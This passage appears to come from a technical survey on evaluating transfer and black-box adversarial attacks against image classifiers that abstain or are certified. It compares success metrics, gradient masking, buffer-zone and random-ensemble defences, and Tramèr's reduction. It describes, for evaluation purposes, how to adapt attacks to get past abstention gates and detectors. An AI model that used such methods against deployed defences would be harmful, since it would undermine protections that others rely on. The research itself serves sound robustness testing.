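The definition also counts any output other than the correct label as a success, so an image distribution could meet the 90% threshold even if the target abstained on every sample. To bound the rate of wrong accepted answers, the attacker has to exclude abstentions from the successes but keep them in the total number of samples.

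## Counting outcomes when the target may abstain

When the target can refuse to answer, the same attack on the same images may have a success rate of 5% or 30%, depending on whether refusals count as successes. This choice does not arise in most black-box tests. Every kind of reply Suya and colleagues consider includes at least a label, and success in the attacks they survey usually means a wrong label on an image the target should have labelled correctly.

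### Five measures from one run

In a hypothetical test, a tester submits 1,000 images to a classifier that may abstain, first unaltered and then altered by a transfer attack, and records both outcomes for each image.

| Before the attack | Correct after | Wrong after | Refused after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 560 | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Refused | 0 | 20 | 130 | 150 |
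| Total | 560 | 105 | 335 | 1,000 |

The tester can summarise these counts in at least five ways.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong accepted answers among images first answered correctly | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Disruption rate | Wrong accepted answers and forced abstentions among the same images | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Accuracy under attack | Correct answers among all images | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
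| Correct-or-refused rate | Correct answers and abstentions among all images | 895 / 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Error rate among answers | Wrong answers among all answers given | 105 / 665 | 15.8% |

The wrong-answer rate is the appropriate measure when the attacker needs the classifier to return a false label. The disruption rate differs only in also counting the 200 forced abstentions, so it is appropriate when the attacker gains from refusals as well.

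Accuracy under attack counts every refusal as a failure, including those for the 130 images that the classifier had refused before anyone altered them. The correct-or-refused rate instead treats refusals as successes, as *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* did when scoring its voting group.

Measures that cover all images or all answers need a clean value for comparison. In this test, the attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 56%, but lowers the correct-or-refused rate only from 95% to 89.5%. The error rate among answers rises from 5.9% to 15.8%. Part of that rise comes from the forced abstentions, which remove 200 correct answers from the denominator. If the classifier had still answered those 200 correctly, the error rate would be 12.1%.

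### Why the clean abstention rate matters

A classifier that refuses every image has a correct-or-refused rate of 100% and an accuracy of zero. The other three measures are undefined because the classifier never answers.

A classifier that rarely answers can look good on almost every measure. Suppose it answers only the ten easiest of 1,000 images and gets all ten right both before and after the attack. Its wrong-answer rate, disruption rate and error rate among answers are all 0%, and its correct-or-refused rate is 100%. Only its accuracy under attack, 1%, shows that it is useless. A report should therefore give the clean abstention rate, which is 99% for this classifier and 15% for the one in the main example. If there is room, the full table of outcomes before and after the attack is better, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

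In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines robustness so that refusing a clean image earns no credit. A classifier is robust on an image only if it labels the unaltered version correctly and then either correctly labels or refuses every altered version within the budget. In the invented test, 760 images (76%) meet this condition under the attack. The correct-or-refused rate is 13.5 points higher because it also includes 130 images that the classifier refused both before and after alteration, and five that it first got wrong and then refused. The 76% is an upper limit because the definition covers every alteration within the budget, and the tester tried only one per image.

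The wrong-answer rate leaves out the 20 images that the classifier first refused and then answered wrongly. These are 13.3% of the images it first refused, whereas the attack succeeded on 5% of the images it first answered correctly. The gate's guarantee is weakest for initially refused images, and an attacker who can choose the starting image may prefer them. The tester should report the 20 images separately.

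### Switching refusals off

In the attack experiments in *Robust Privacy*, the smoothed classifier always returns the winner of the vote and never abstains. One experiment tests an attack that tries to reconstruct a typical face of a person in a classifier's training data. The attacker makes small changes to a synthetic picture and watches when the label changes. Refusals alone could defeat this attack, so switching them off lets a tester measure the effect of smoothing separately.

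Under this protocol, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against the unprotected classifier and 4% of the time against the smoothed one at σ = 0.1 with 100 noisy copies. Refusals cannot explain the drop. Lower accuracy might explain some of it, but the success rate had already dropped to 21% at σ = 0.05, where the classifier was still 98.4% accurate.

Refusals could have badly distorted the result, because some runs used only ten noisy copies. If two classes were equally likely to receive each vote, all ten votes would still agree about 0.2% of the time. Because this exceeds 0.1%, PREDICT with α = 0.001 would refuse every picture, and any attack that needs labels would fail.

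The same protocol is useful in transfer tests. Suppose that, with the gate off, the hypothetical classifier mislabels 80 of the 200 images on which the attack had forced an abstention. It then mislabels 15% of the original 800 images, compared with 5% when the gate is on. Users of the gated classifier would experience the 5% rate, and the difference of 10 percentage points is the protection that comes from abstaining. If the rate is low even with the gate off, the attack failed for some other reason, possibly because the surrogate is a poor match for the target.

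When a smoothed target is allowed to abstain, a report should give the number of noisy copies of each input alongside the abstention rate, because the rate can depend on that number. *Robust Privacy* gives certified results for medical insurance records in which the abstention rate at σ = 1.0 was 8.12% with 1,000 copies and 3.63% with 5,000.

### White-box comparisons and gradient masking

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so the best white-box attack should succeed at least as often. If a transfer attack does better, the white-box attack is faulty. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the target's gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial images exist nearby. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it uses the surrogate's gradients.

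Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how masking can arise from nothing more than the scale of the class scores. Let z_i be the score of class i, p_i the probability that the network assigns to it, and y the correct class. The usual loss is −log p_y, and its gradient is

∇loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i

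When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient almost disappears. With two classes and a lead of 2 for the correct class, 1 − p_y is about 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but reduces 1 − p_y to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients vanished at almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

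Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, the standard test, includes a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. It also includes Square Attack, which uses queries instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The reduction was more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

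A white-box comparison also shows how many adversarial errors a poorly matched surrogate misses. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 91.9% of unaltered images correctly. PGD images made on a normally trained VGG-19 at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 88.8%. Images made on an adversarially trained network lowered it to 71.7%, and ten steps of white-box PGD to 46.7%.

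Mustafa and colleagues argue that their gradients are not masked because white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and larger budgets lower accuracy. Failing one of these checks suggests masking, but passing them all does not rule it out, because a white-box attack weakened by masking may still beat a transfer attack from a poorly matched surrogate. Croce and Hein also found tests like PGD with a fixed step size and the usual loss unreliable, so 46.7% is only an upper limit on the classifier's robust accuracy.

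### Adapting the attack to the abstention rule

An attack that ignores the abstention rule can make a gated classifier look secure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed them all. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Tramèr found that most later evaluations tested detectors only against fixed attacks that did not try to avoid detection.

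Standard attack software usually counts any output other than the correct label as a success. If a tester gives it the eleven outputs of a CIFAR-10 GloRo surrogate, it may accept an image that the surrogate merely refuses. A tester who wants wrong accepted answers needs a goal that includes the gate. With scores z_i, limits K_i on how fast each score can change, and a gate radius r, the attack can choose a wrong class k and maximise

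m(x′) = min over i ≠ k of [ z_k − z_i − (K_k + K_i) r ]

The surrogate accepts class k when m is positive. If both limits are 1 and r = 0.14, the wrong class must lead every rival by more than 0.28 to be accepted. If it leads by only 0.20, the image has crossed the decision boundary, but the surrogate still abstains. That image is already a success for a tester who wants to force abstentions, so forcing abstentions and getting a wrong class accepted need separate attacks.

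Stopping an attack as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong label is a bad idea, even against targets that always answer. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for many more steps. The surrogate's loss did not reliably indicate success on the target either. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss kept rising throughout the run.

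### Matching budgets, knowledge and computing time

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same norm, budget and information. Suya and colleagues re-examined a hybrid attack, ODS-RGF, which needed an average of 1,242 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, but had four surrogates that Square Attack lacked. They gave Square Attack the same surrogates, first trying transfer and then using queries only on the images that had not transferred. Its average fell to 117 queries, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

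Easy settings can hide differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues found that almost every attack on a normal target approached 100% success with a large enough budget, but some stayed below 60% when the budget was halved to 8/255. They recommend including small budgets, adversarially trained targets and attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

They also recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and, when computing time is limited, comparing attacks by the time they take. In a test that required a particular wrong label, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps. Even then, it took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps would have favoured the slower attack.

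When comparing two abstaining classifiers, the tester should also match their abstention rates on clean images. A classifier that abstains on 40% of clean images can easily have a lower wrong-answer rate than one that abstains on 15%, because it has already excluded the difficult cases. If the abstention thresholds are adjustable, the tester can set both classifiers to abstain on the same share of clean images before the attack.

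### Intervals around small counts

Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 500 images, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.6% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same limit.

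Abstention widens these limits for the error rate among answers. If the target answers only 20 of the 500 attacked images and gets them all right, the true value of that error rate could still be as high as 14%. In the main example, 40 wrong accepted answers among 800 images give a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 6.7%.

Two attacks on the same images need a paired comparison. Suppose a second attack causes 48 wrong accepted answers on those 800 images. It succeeds on 15 images where the first attack failed and fails on seven where the first succeeded. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time, so the eight extra successes are weak evidence that the second attack is better.

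These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Another surrogate or a better attack might succeed more often, and that uncertainty is usually larger in a transfer test.

### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

Tramèr shows how to check a claim about detection without running an attack. He proves that a detector, a classifier that may abstain, can be used to build an ordinary classifier that is equally robust at half the distance. The proof holds for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

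Suppose the detector is robust up to distance ε by the definition given earlier. The new classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean image x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it refuses, there is an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ for the search to find, because x itself is one. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x, so its label is also correct.

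A classifier built this way may be far too slow to run, because it has to find an accepted image within a given distance, which is a hard optimisation problem for a deep network. A strong detector therefore does not provide a practical robust classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a shortage of data rather than computation limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. He concludes that we should be as suspicious of a detector that implies a record-breaking robust classifier as of a direct claim to have built one, although he acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

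Some papers report only how often a detector wrongly rejects clean images and how often it misses adversarial ones. Tramèr adds these two rates to the ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on the share of images where the detector is not robust. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the sum was 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, so the claimed rates implied robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares this and four other CIFAR-10 detectors with the best classifier Tramèr knew of that used no extra data.

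| Detector's budget | Robust accuracy claimed, allowing refusals | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| ℓ2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |

Across three datasets, the results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Attacks had already broken many of these detectors. One paper claimed robustness on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. A tester using this check now should replace the last column with current results.

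The check also depends on using the right measure. If the invented test had used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its 76% would imply a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is believable because it is a little below the 79% in the table. Using the correct-or-refused rate of 89.5% instead would wrongly suggest a breakthrough.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector that refuses any image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2 is robust at ε. A certified gate doubles the distance in the same way. Tramèr notes that a certified classifier carries out the construction quickly but approximately, because it also refuses safe images that it cannot certify. However, a gate at 36/255 would lower the largest LipNeXt's accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 81.7%.

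In the best certified results Tramèr compared, classifiers did about as well as detectors, which can abstain, did at twice the radius. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and the network with a trained abstain class from Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. The figures were 33% for a certified classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the abstaining network at 16/255. A fair comparison between a certified detector and an ordinary certified classifier should therefore use half the detector's radius for the classifier.

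## Results against classifiers that abstain

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, by Kevin Shi, Daniel Hsu and Allison Bishop, is the closest published match to a transfer test on an abstaining target. Their group of voting networks has no robustness certificate, but they prove a limit on the attacker's chance of success under an assumption that a tester can check.

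### How the random ensemble works

The ensemble replaces one ten-class problem with many two-class problems. For each of its M networks, the defender tosses a coin for every class and assigns the class to group +1 or group −1. One network might learn to separate cats, ships, frogs and trucks from everything else. The training images and method are public, and only the coin tosses are secret. The attacker never sees any individual network's output.

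A class's code word is the list of its M coin tosses. Given a new picture, the M networks produce a list of +1s and −1s, and the classifier counts the places where this list differs from each code word. It returns the class whose code word differs in the fewest places if that number is less than Mr, where r is a threshold the defender chooses. Otherwise, it abstains.

Suppose M = 100 and r = 0.1. The code words for "cat" and "dog" come from separate coin tosses, so they differ in about 50 places. If all the networks' outputs are initially correct for a cat picture, an attacker who wants "dog" must flip at least 41 of those 50 outputs and leave the other 50 alone. Flipping between 10 and 40 of them causes an abstention. Getting a wrong answer accepted therefore takes about four times as many flips as forcing an abstention.

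### The assumption and the theorem

The theorem links the security of the whole ensemble to that of one network. The attacker wants an altered image of class y to be classified as a wrong class t. The network puts y and t in opposite groups, and the attacker cannot query it and does not know how it groups the other eight classes. Let δ be the share of possible groupings for which the altered image does not change the network's output.

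Shi and colleagues assume that no change within the budget can make δ negligible. In their formal version, δ may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/N. This gives no particular value for ten classes, so a tester has to measure δ. If δ is more than twice r, the attacker's chance ε of getting class t accepted satisfies

ε < exp( −2M (δ/2 − r)² )

The proof counts how often a network's output on the altered picture agrees with the code word of t. In half of all cases, y and t are in the same group, and the attacker may get agreement for free. In the other half, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 − δ. Agreement therefore has a probability of at most

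½ + ½ (1 − δ) = 1 − δ/2

Across M independent networks, the expected number of disagreements is at least Mδ/2, but the attack can succeed only if there are fewer than Mr. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely such a count is to fall far from its average.

The table shows this calculation for M = 100 and r = 0.1. The last column uses the exact binomial probability of fewer than ten disagreements instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

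| Failure rate δ | Bound for one chosen wrong class | Bound for any wrong class | Exact probability for one chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.00004 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | None | 0.055 |

An attacker who accepts any wrong class has N − 1 possible targets, which multiplies the bound by up to nine on CIFAR-10. The proof includes this factor at one step, but the final theorem omits it. At δ = 0.3, the multiplied bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

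At δ = 0.3, using 1,000 networks lowers the bound to 0.007 for one class and 0.06 for any class, but each picture then needs 1,000 network runs. At δ = 0.2 or below, no number of networks produces a bound, because δ/2 no longer exceeds r. The defender can lower r only so far, because r must stay above the networks' ordinary error rate or the ensemble will refuse too many clean pictures. Shi and colleagues note that adversarial training therefore suits this design badly, since it makes the individual networks less accurate.

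The theorem also allows one round of queries, which the attacker must choose before seeing any answers. This part of the proof is less convincing. Shi and colleagues argue that the attacker learns almost nothing about any one network from the answers, because a single network affects an answer only when the others are exactly at the threshold. They calculate the probability of this as the share of all possible outputs that are at the threshold, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query in this example.

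That count treats every combination of outputs as equally likely, but the outputs for a recognisable picture cluster around the code word of its class. If each network disagrees with that code word 10% of the time, the other 99 networks are exactly at the threshold with probability about 13%. The argument does not cover such pictures, and an attacker can look for them. The bound for transfer attacks without queries does not rely on this count, so it still holds if δ is large enough.

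### Two experiments on CIFAR-10

To check the assumption, Shi and colleagues trained 40 networks on random splits of the CIFAR-10 classes. Their surrogate was an ordinary ten-class, 28-layer wide residual network. They used PGD and a momentum attack at 8/255 to push every test image towards each wrong class, and counted how often this changed the output of the networks that separated that class from the true one.

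For most pairs of classes, the attacks failed often enough to support the assumption. The exception was the frog class, since many pictures of other classes were vulnerable when the attacker pushed them towards "frog". The average success rate was highest for deer. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs look so distinct from the other nine classes that a network learns a separate frog detector whichever group the frogs are in.

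This exception covers only one class in ten, but it matters because an attacker who accepts any wrong label can choose "frog" for every picture that doesn't already show one. The bound is therefore only as good as δ for that class. The experiment also gives only a rough estimate of δ. On average, only about 20 of the 40 networks separate a given pair of classes, so a true success rate of 50% on one picture could easily be measured as 30% or 70%.

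A standard ten-class surrogate is also a weak test of an assumption that covers every possible change to an image. Once y and t are in opposite groups, the other eight CIFAR-10 classes can be grouped in only 2⁸ = 256 ways. An attacker could train a network on each grouping, or on a random sample of them, and look for one change that fools most of the networks. If one change works for most groupings, the attacker doesn't need to guess the defender's coin tosses. With 1,000 classes, training a network for every grouping would be impossible, but sampling would still work.

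The second experiment attacked the full ensemble with a query-trained surrogate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used ten rounds of data augmentation, whereas the theorem covers only one. Shi and colleagues report good adversarial accuracy when r is small, but there are several reasons to treat this as weak evidence:

- The surrogate was a fully connected network with two layers, which is a poor model for colour photographs.
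- The attack was single-step FGSM, with no attempt to get past the abstention rule.
- The surrogate learned from a version of the ensemble that never abstained.
- The results appear only as curves of accuracy against r, without a table of wrong answers and abstentions.

A small r also makes the ensemble abstain on more images of every kind, and part of the high adversarial accuracy comes from counting those abstentions as successes.

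### Buffer zones

*Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes another group of networks that can abstain, returning a label only if all of them agree. The networks learn the same ten classes, but each receives its own version of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the defender adds a fixed random offset to 35% of the pixels and resizes the picture to between 32 and 104 pixels across. The defender trains each network on pictures transformed in this way and keeps the transformations secret.

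The images on which the networks disagree form a buffer between the classes, and the attacker has to move an image all the way across it. Unlike the gap around a certified gate, this buffer has no proven width. Mahmood and colleagues argue that the transformations change the attacker's noise differently for each network. On CIFAR-10, only the resizing does this, because adding an offset to an attacked image leaves the noise unchanged. The offsets can therefore help only by making the networks learn different things.

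The attacker in their main test is much stronger than the one Shi and colleagues used. It has all 50,000 training images, gets labels from the target, and trains a small convolutional surrogate over four rounds of augmentation. This takes at least 400,000 queries against a target that never abstains. FGSM had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. For the ten-step attacks, the paper lists a value of 0.005. If that is the step size, the ten steps add up to the same budget.

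Mahmood and colleagues attacked 1,000 test pictures that the target had labelled correctly. They counted an attack as a success only if the target gave a wrong label instead of abstaining. The table gives results in per cent for the strongest attack on each CIFAR-10 target, which was nearly always the momentum attack.

| Target | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 72 | 93 |
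| Buffer zones, two networks | 32 | 85 |
| Buffer zones, four networks | 14 | 81 |
| Buffer zones, eight networks | 7 | 76 |
| Two different network designs, no transformations | 37 | 85 |
| One network, refuses below 70% confidence | 48 | 90 |
| One network, refuses below 95% confidence | 23 | 85 |
| One network, refuses below 99% confidence | 11 | 79 |
| Adversarially trained network, always answers | 55 | 86 |

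Eight networks reduced the attack's success rate to a tenth of the undefended rate but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Mahmood and colleagues combine the two figures by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail. The result is the share of all pictures that the target labels correctly without an attack and, under attack, either still labels correctly or abstains on. It is about 71% for eight networks and 70% for four, compared with 26% for the undefended network. Four networks therefore do almost as well as eight on this measure and label more clean pictures correctly.

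The group's secrets may matter less than these results suggest. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network that refuses to classify images when its confidence is below 95% has the same clean accuracy as two transformed networks and a lower attack success rate. With a 99% threshold, it matches the combined score of the four-network group. Most of the protection in this test may therefore come from refusing uncertain images, however they are identified.

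### How much do queries help against a target that refuses?

Mahmood and colleagues also ran the attack without queries, training the surrogate on the original labels. They conclude that this version is never stronger than the one with queries, but their CIFAR-10 figures for the momentum attack do not support this.

| Target | Success without queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 62% | 72% |
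| Buffer zones, two networks | 30% | 32% |
| Buffer zones, four networks | 16% | 14% |
| Buffer zones, eight networks | 10% | 7% |

Queries raised the attack's success rate by ten points against the undefended network but had no clear effect against the groups of networks that can abstain. Success rates sometimes fell slightly with queries, but this could be chance, since each rate comes from 1,000 pictures. A tester with only the public training data could have learned almost as much about these targets without sending them hundreds of thousands of queries.

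A likely reason is that refusals remove labels from the surrogate's training set. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) dropped every refused image to avoid modifying the attack. They leave open whether a surrogate trained on refusals, with a modified attack, would do better. But lost labels cannot explain most of the protection, because buffer zones also did well against attackers who made no queries.

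### Nine defences under the same attacks

*Beware the Black-Box* compares buffer zones with eight other defences. Only one of the eight, "The Odds are Odd" (Odds), can also abstain. It adds random noise to an image 256 times and checks how the class scores move. If they move in a way typical of adversarial images, Odds rejects the image.

The table gives CIFAR-10 success rates for the momentum attack without queries, calculated from the accuracies that Mahmood and colleagues report. As before, a refusal counts as a failed attack.

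| Defence | Main idea | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 | 0 |
| Buffer zones, eight networks | Refuses if networks disagree | 10.8 | 17.1 |
| Buffer zones, two networks | Refuses if networks disagree | 30.1 | 7.7 |
| Odds | Refuses if scores react oddly to noise | 38.3 | 21.4 |
| BaRT, one transformation | Random image transformation | 52.7 | 7.1 |
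| BaRT, ten transformations | Random image transformations | 63.5 | 44.1 |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over resized copies | 60.0 | 9.6 |
| Feature distillation | Compresses the picture | 60.6 | 21.5 |
| ADP | Trains networks to make different mistakes | 61.5 | −1.5 |
| k-WTA | Uses an activation function with jumps | 61.5 | 5.3 |
| ECOC | Uses code words, always answers | 61.9 | 3.7 |
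| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture | 63.6 | 4.3 |

Only the two defences that can abstain, buffer zones and Odds, lowered the success rate by more than nine points. Against the query-trained surrogate with all the training data, eight-network buffer zones raised accuracy under the momentum attack by 66.7 points and Odds raised it by 31.9. The other seven defences gained less than 25 points under every attack.

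Like the random ensemble, ECOC gives each class a code word, but it always returns the nearest class instead of abstaining. It offered no protection here. This shows that code words alone are not enough, but it does not isolate the effect of abstaining, because ECOC also used only four networks and a fixed code.

Odds was much less reliable than buffer zones. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, it gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. Its designers tuned it on one kind of adversarial image, and the poor Fashion-MNIST result suggests that it does not generalise well. Mahmood and colleagues note that earlier white-box attacks had already defeated it.

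How strong each target appears depends on the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that causes an error, fooled even the undefended network on only 7.7% of images, and the eight-network group on 0.2%. Images that barely cross the surrogate's boundary rarely transfer, least of all to a target with a buffer. A tester who ran only this attack would conclude that every target in the table was fairly secure.

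The success rates also leave out forced abstentions. The 89.2% of pictures on which the attack failed against eight networks include some that were labeled correctly and some that received no label, and neither study separates the two. A group that needs unanimous agreement abstains as soon as one network's label changes, so the attack could disrupt far more than 10.8% of pictures. The 17.1-point loss in clean accuracy also combines abstentions with mistakes.

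These experiments are also not independent, because Mahmood, van Dijk and Phuong Ha Nguyen worked on both papers and both use the same small surrogate. Their momentum attack is weak by the standards of the 2026 ranking discussed earlier. An updated test would use OPS or a similar attack and several surrogates, each trained with its own random offsets and the published image sizes.

Mahmood and colleagues considered a surrogate that imitates the group but argued that the possible transformations are too many to try. They left a test with a smaller, representative set to future work. The attacker may not need the exact transformations if images that fool a few imitations also fool the real group. Until someone runs that test, the 7% and 11% success rates apply only to an attacker who ignores what is publicly known about the design.

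### Rejection by confidence and by distance

A confidence threshold takes the least computation of any way to make a classifier abstain, since it needs no retraining and only one network. It worked well on CIFAR-10 but not on Fashion-MNIST, where the best attack still succeeded on 50% of pictures at a threshold of 99%, compared with 33% against two transformed networks with the same clean accuracy of 85%.

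Mahmood and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep changing the picture until the surrogate is highly confident in the wrong class. Most of their attacks were not designed to do this, so the success rates for the single networks in the CIFAR-10 table are probably lower than an informed attacker would achieve. The same may be true of the buffer-zone results.

A classifier can also refuse pictures that are far from its training data, about which an ordinary network can be very confident. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) computes scores for each class from three layers of the network. These scores fall as a picture moves away from the class's training pictures. The classifier combines the scores from the three layers and refuses if no class has a combined score above a threshold.

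The defense uses several layers because an attacker can often make a picture look normal at the last one. At that layer, the altered picture may sit among training pictures of the wrong class, even though it still looks unusual at earlier layers. Using several layers means the attacker has to fool all of them at once.

Sotgiu and colleagues tested this with a white-box attack, so their results do not measure transfer. They set the threshold to refuse 10% of clean pictures and averaged over five runs of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures each. Their attack lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the strongest wrong class, leaving the refusal option out of the goal. With s_i for the score of class i and y for the correct class, it minimises

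s_y(x′) − max over wrong classes j of s_j(x′)

As the ℓ2 budget grew, the classifier at first abstained on more images. At larger budgets, the altered images became hard to distinguish from real members of the wrong class, and the defence began to fail. The defence worked better with three layers than with only the last one.

Because of this pattern, results at a single budget can mislead. A classifier might refuse many images and give almost no wrong answers at a small budget, yet fail at a moderately larger one. Sotgiu and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the defence fails completely. If accuracy never reaches zero, even with changes large enough to replace the picture, the attack is probably faulty.

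To use the goal above, a transfer attacker would add a similar distance rule to the surrogate. This should work best if the surrogate's layers represent images much as the target's do, which a tester would have to check.

### Why abstaining can help in theory

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) develop a theory of when abstention works and prove that in one setting a classifier must be able to abstain to be secure. They place earlier work by Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) among the defences that reject adversarial images with low confidence or judge them by the predictions for altered copies.

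Balcan and colleagues model an attack on a network's features, the list of numbers that represents a picture just before the last layer. These numbers can be treated as a point in space, and a tiny change to the picture can move that point a long way. The researchers therefore let the attacker move the point any distance, but only along randomly drawn directions. The attacker knows the network, the picture and the available directions, so this is not a black-box model.

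A classifier that must always answer assigns every point in feature space to a class. In a ball so large that all the ordinary pictures lie close to its centre, at least one class fills no more than half the volume. If an attacker moves a picture of that class a suitable distance in a random direction, it lands on a random point in the ball, which belongs to another class about half the time. The attack therefore succeeds with a probability of nearly one half on almost every picture of that class, however well the classes are separated.

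A classifier that abstains can leave most of the space empty. Balcan and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour rule described at the start, which answers only if a training example lies within a distance τ. To get a wrong answer, the attacker must now hit a small ball around a training example of another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, there are m training examples and the space has n dimensions, the chance of success along one random direction is at most roughly

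m · (c τ / r)^(n−1)

Here c is a constant and r is a distance, unrelated to the threshold of the random ensemble. If c = 1 and τ is half of r, each training example contributes about 1/4 in three dimensions. In 512 dimensions, each contributes about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, so the attacker has no realistic chance even with 50,000 examples. Reducing τ lowers the chance further but makes the classifier abstain on more clean images.

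The protection depends on the attacker having little choice of direction. If the attacker can combine n₃ random directions, the exponent falls to n − n₃, and the bound disappears when the attacker controls all n dimensions. The result also covers only wrong answers, not abstentions. A large enough move along most directions takes the picture away from every training example, so the same attacker can nearly always force the classifier to abstain.

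A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient, and if the surrogate's features resemble the target's, the change may lead straight to another class. If the surrogate is badly matched, the direction may be closer to random for the target, and a classifier that abstains would then abstain on most of the altered images. This would fit the low success rates of the small, generic surrogates in the buffer-zone tests, although neither of those studies compared the features of surrogate and target.

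## Results against certified classifiers

An attack on a certified classifier can succeed outside the certified radius, where the certificate does not apply. If an attack succeeds inside the radius, the proof or the software is wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from direct queries or white-box attacks. The 2026 ranking by Wang, Ge and colleagues included transfer attacks on an "RS" target, but it used ImageNet-type images and perturbations far outside any certificate discussed so far. None of the studies below clearly tests transfer attacks on a smoothed or Lipschitz CIFAR-10 classifier, although one may have done so without stating it.

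### Randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, certifies against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. The ℓ0 norm measures such an attack by counting the changed pixels. The classifier takes a vote over many copies of the image, each of which keeps k randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. If the attacker changes only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them, so the votes from those copies stay the same.

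Suppose the picture has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them. The share of possible copies that contain at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote, so the top class is safe if its share exceeds ½ + Δ.

The classifier that Levine and Feizi attacked takes a vote over many copies of an MNIST digit, each keeping a random 45 of its 784 pixels. Changing eight pixels affects about 38% of the copies, so the top class needs more than 88% of the vote for the prediction to be certified against eight-pixel changes. Half of the test digits were certified against changes to at least eight pixels.

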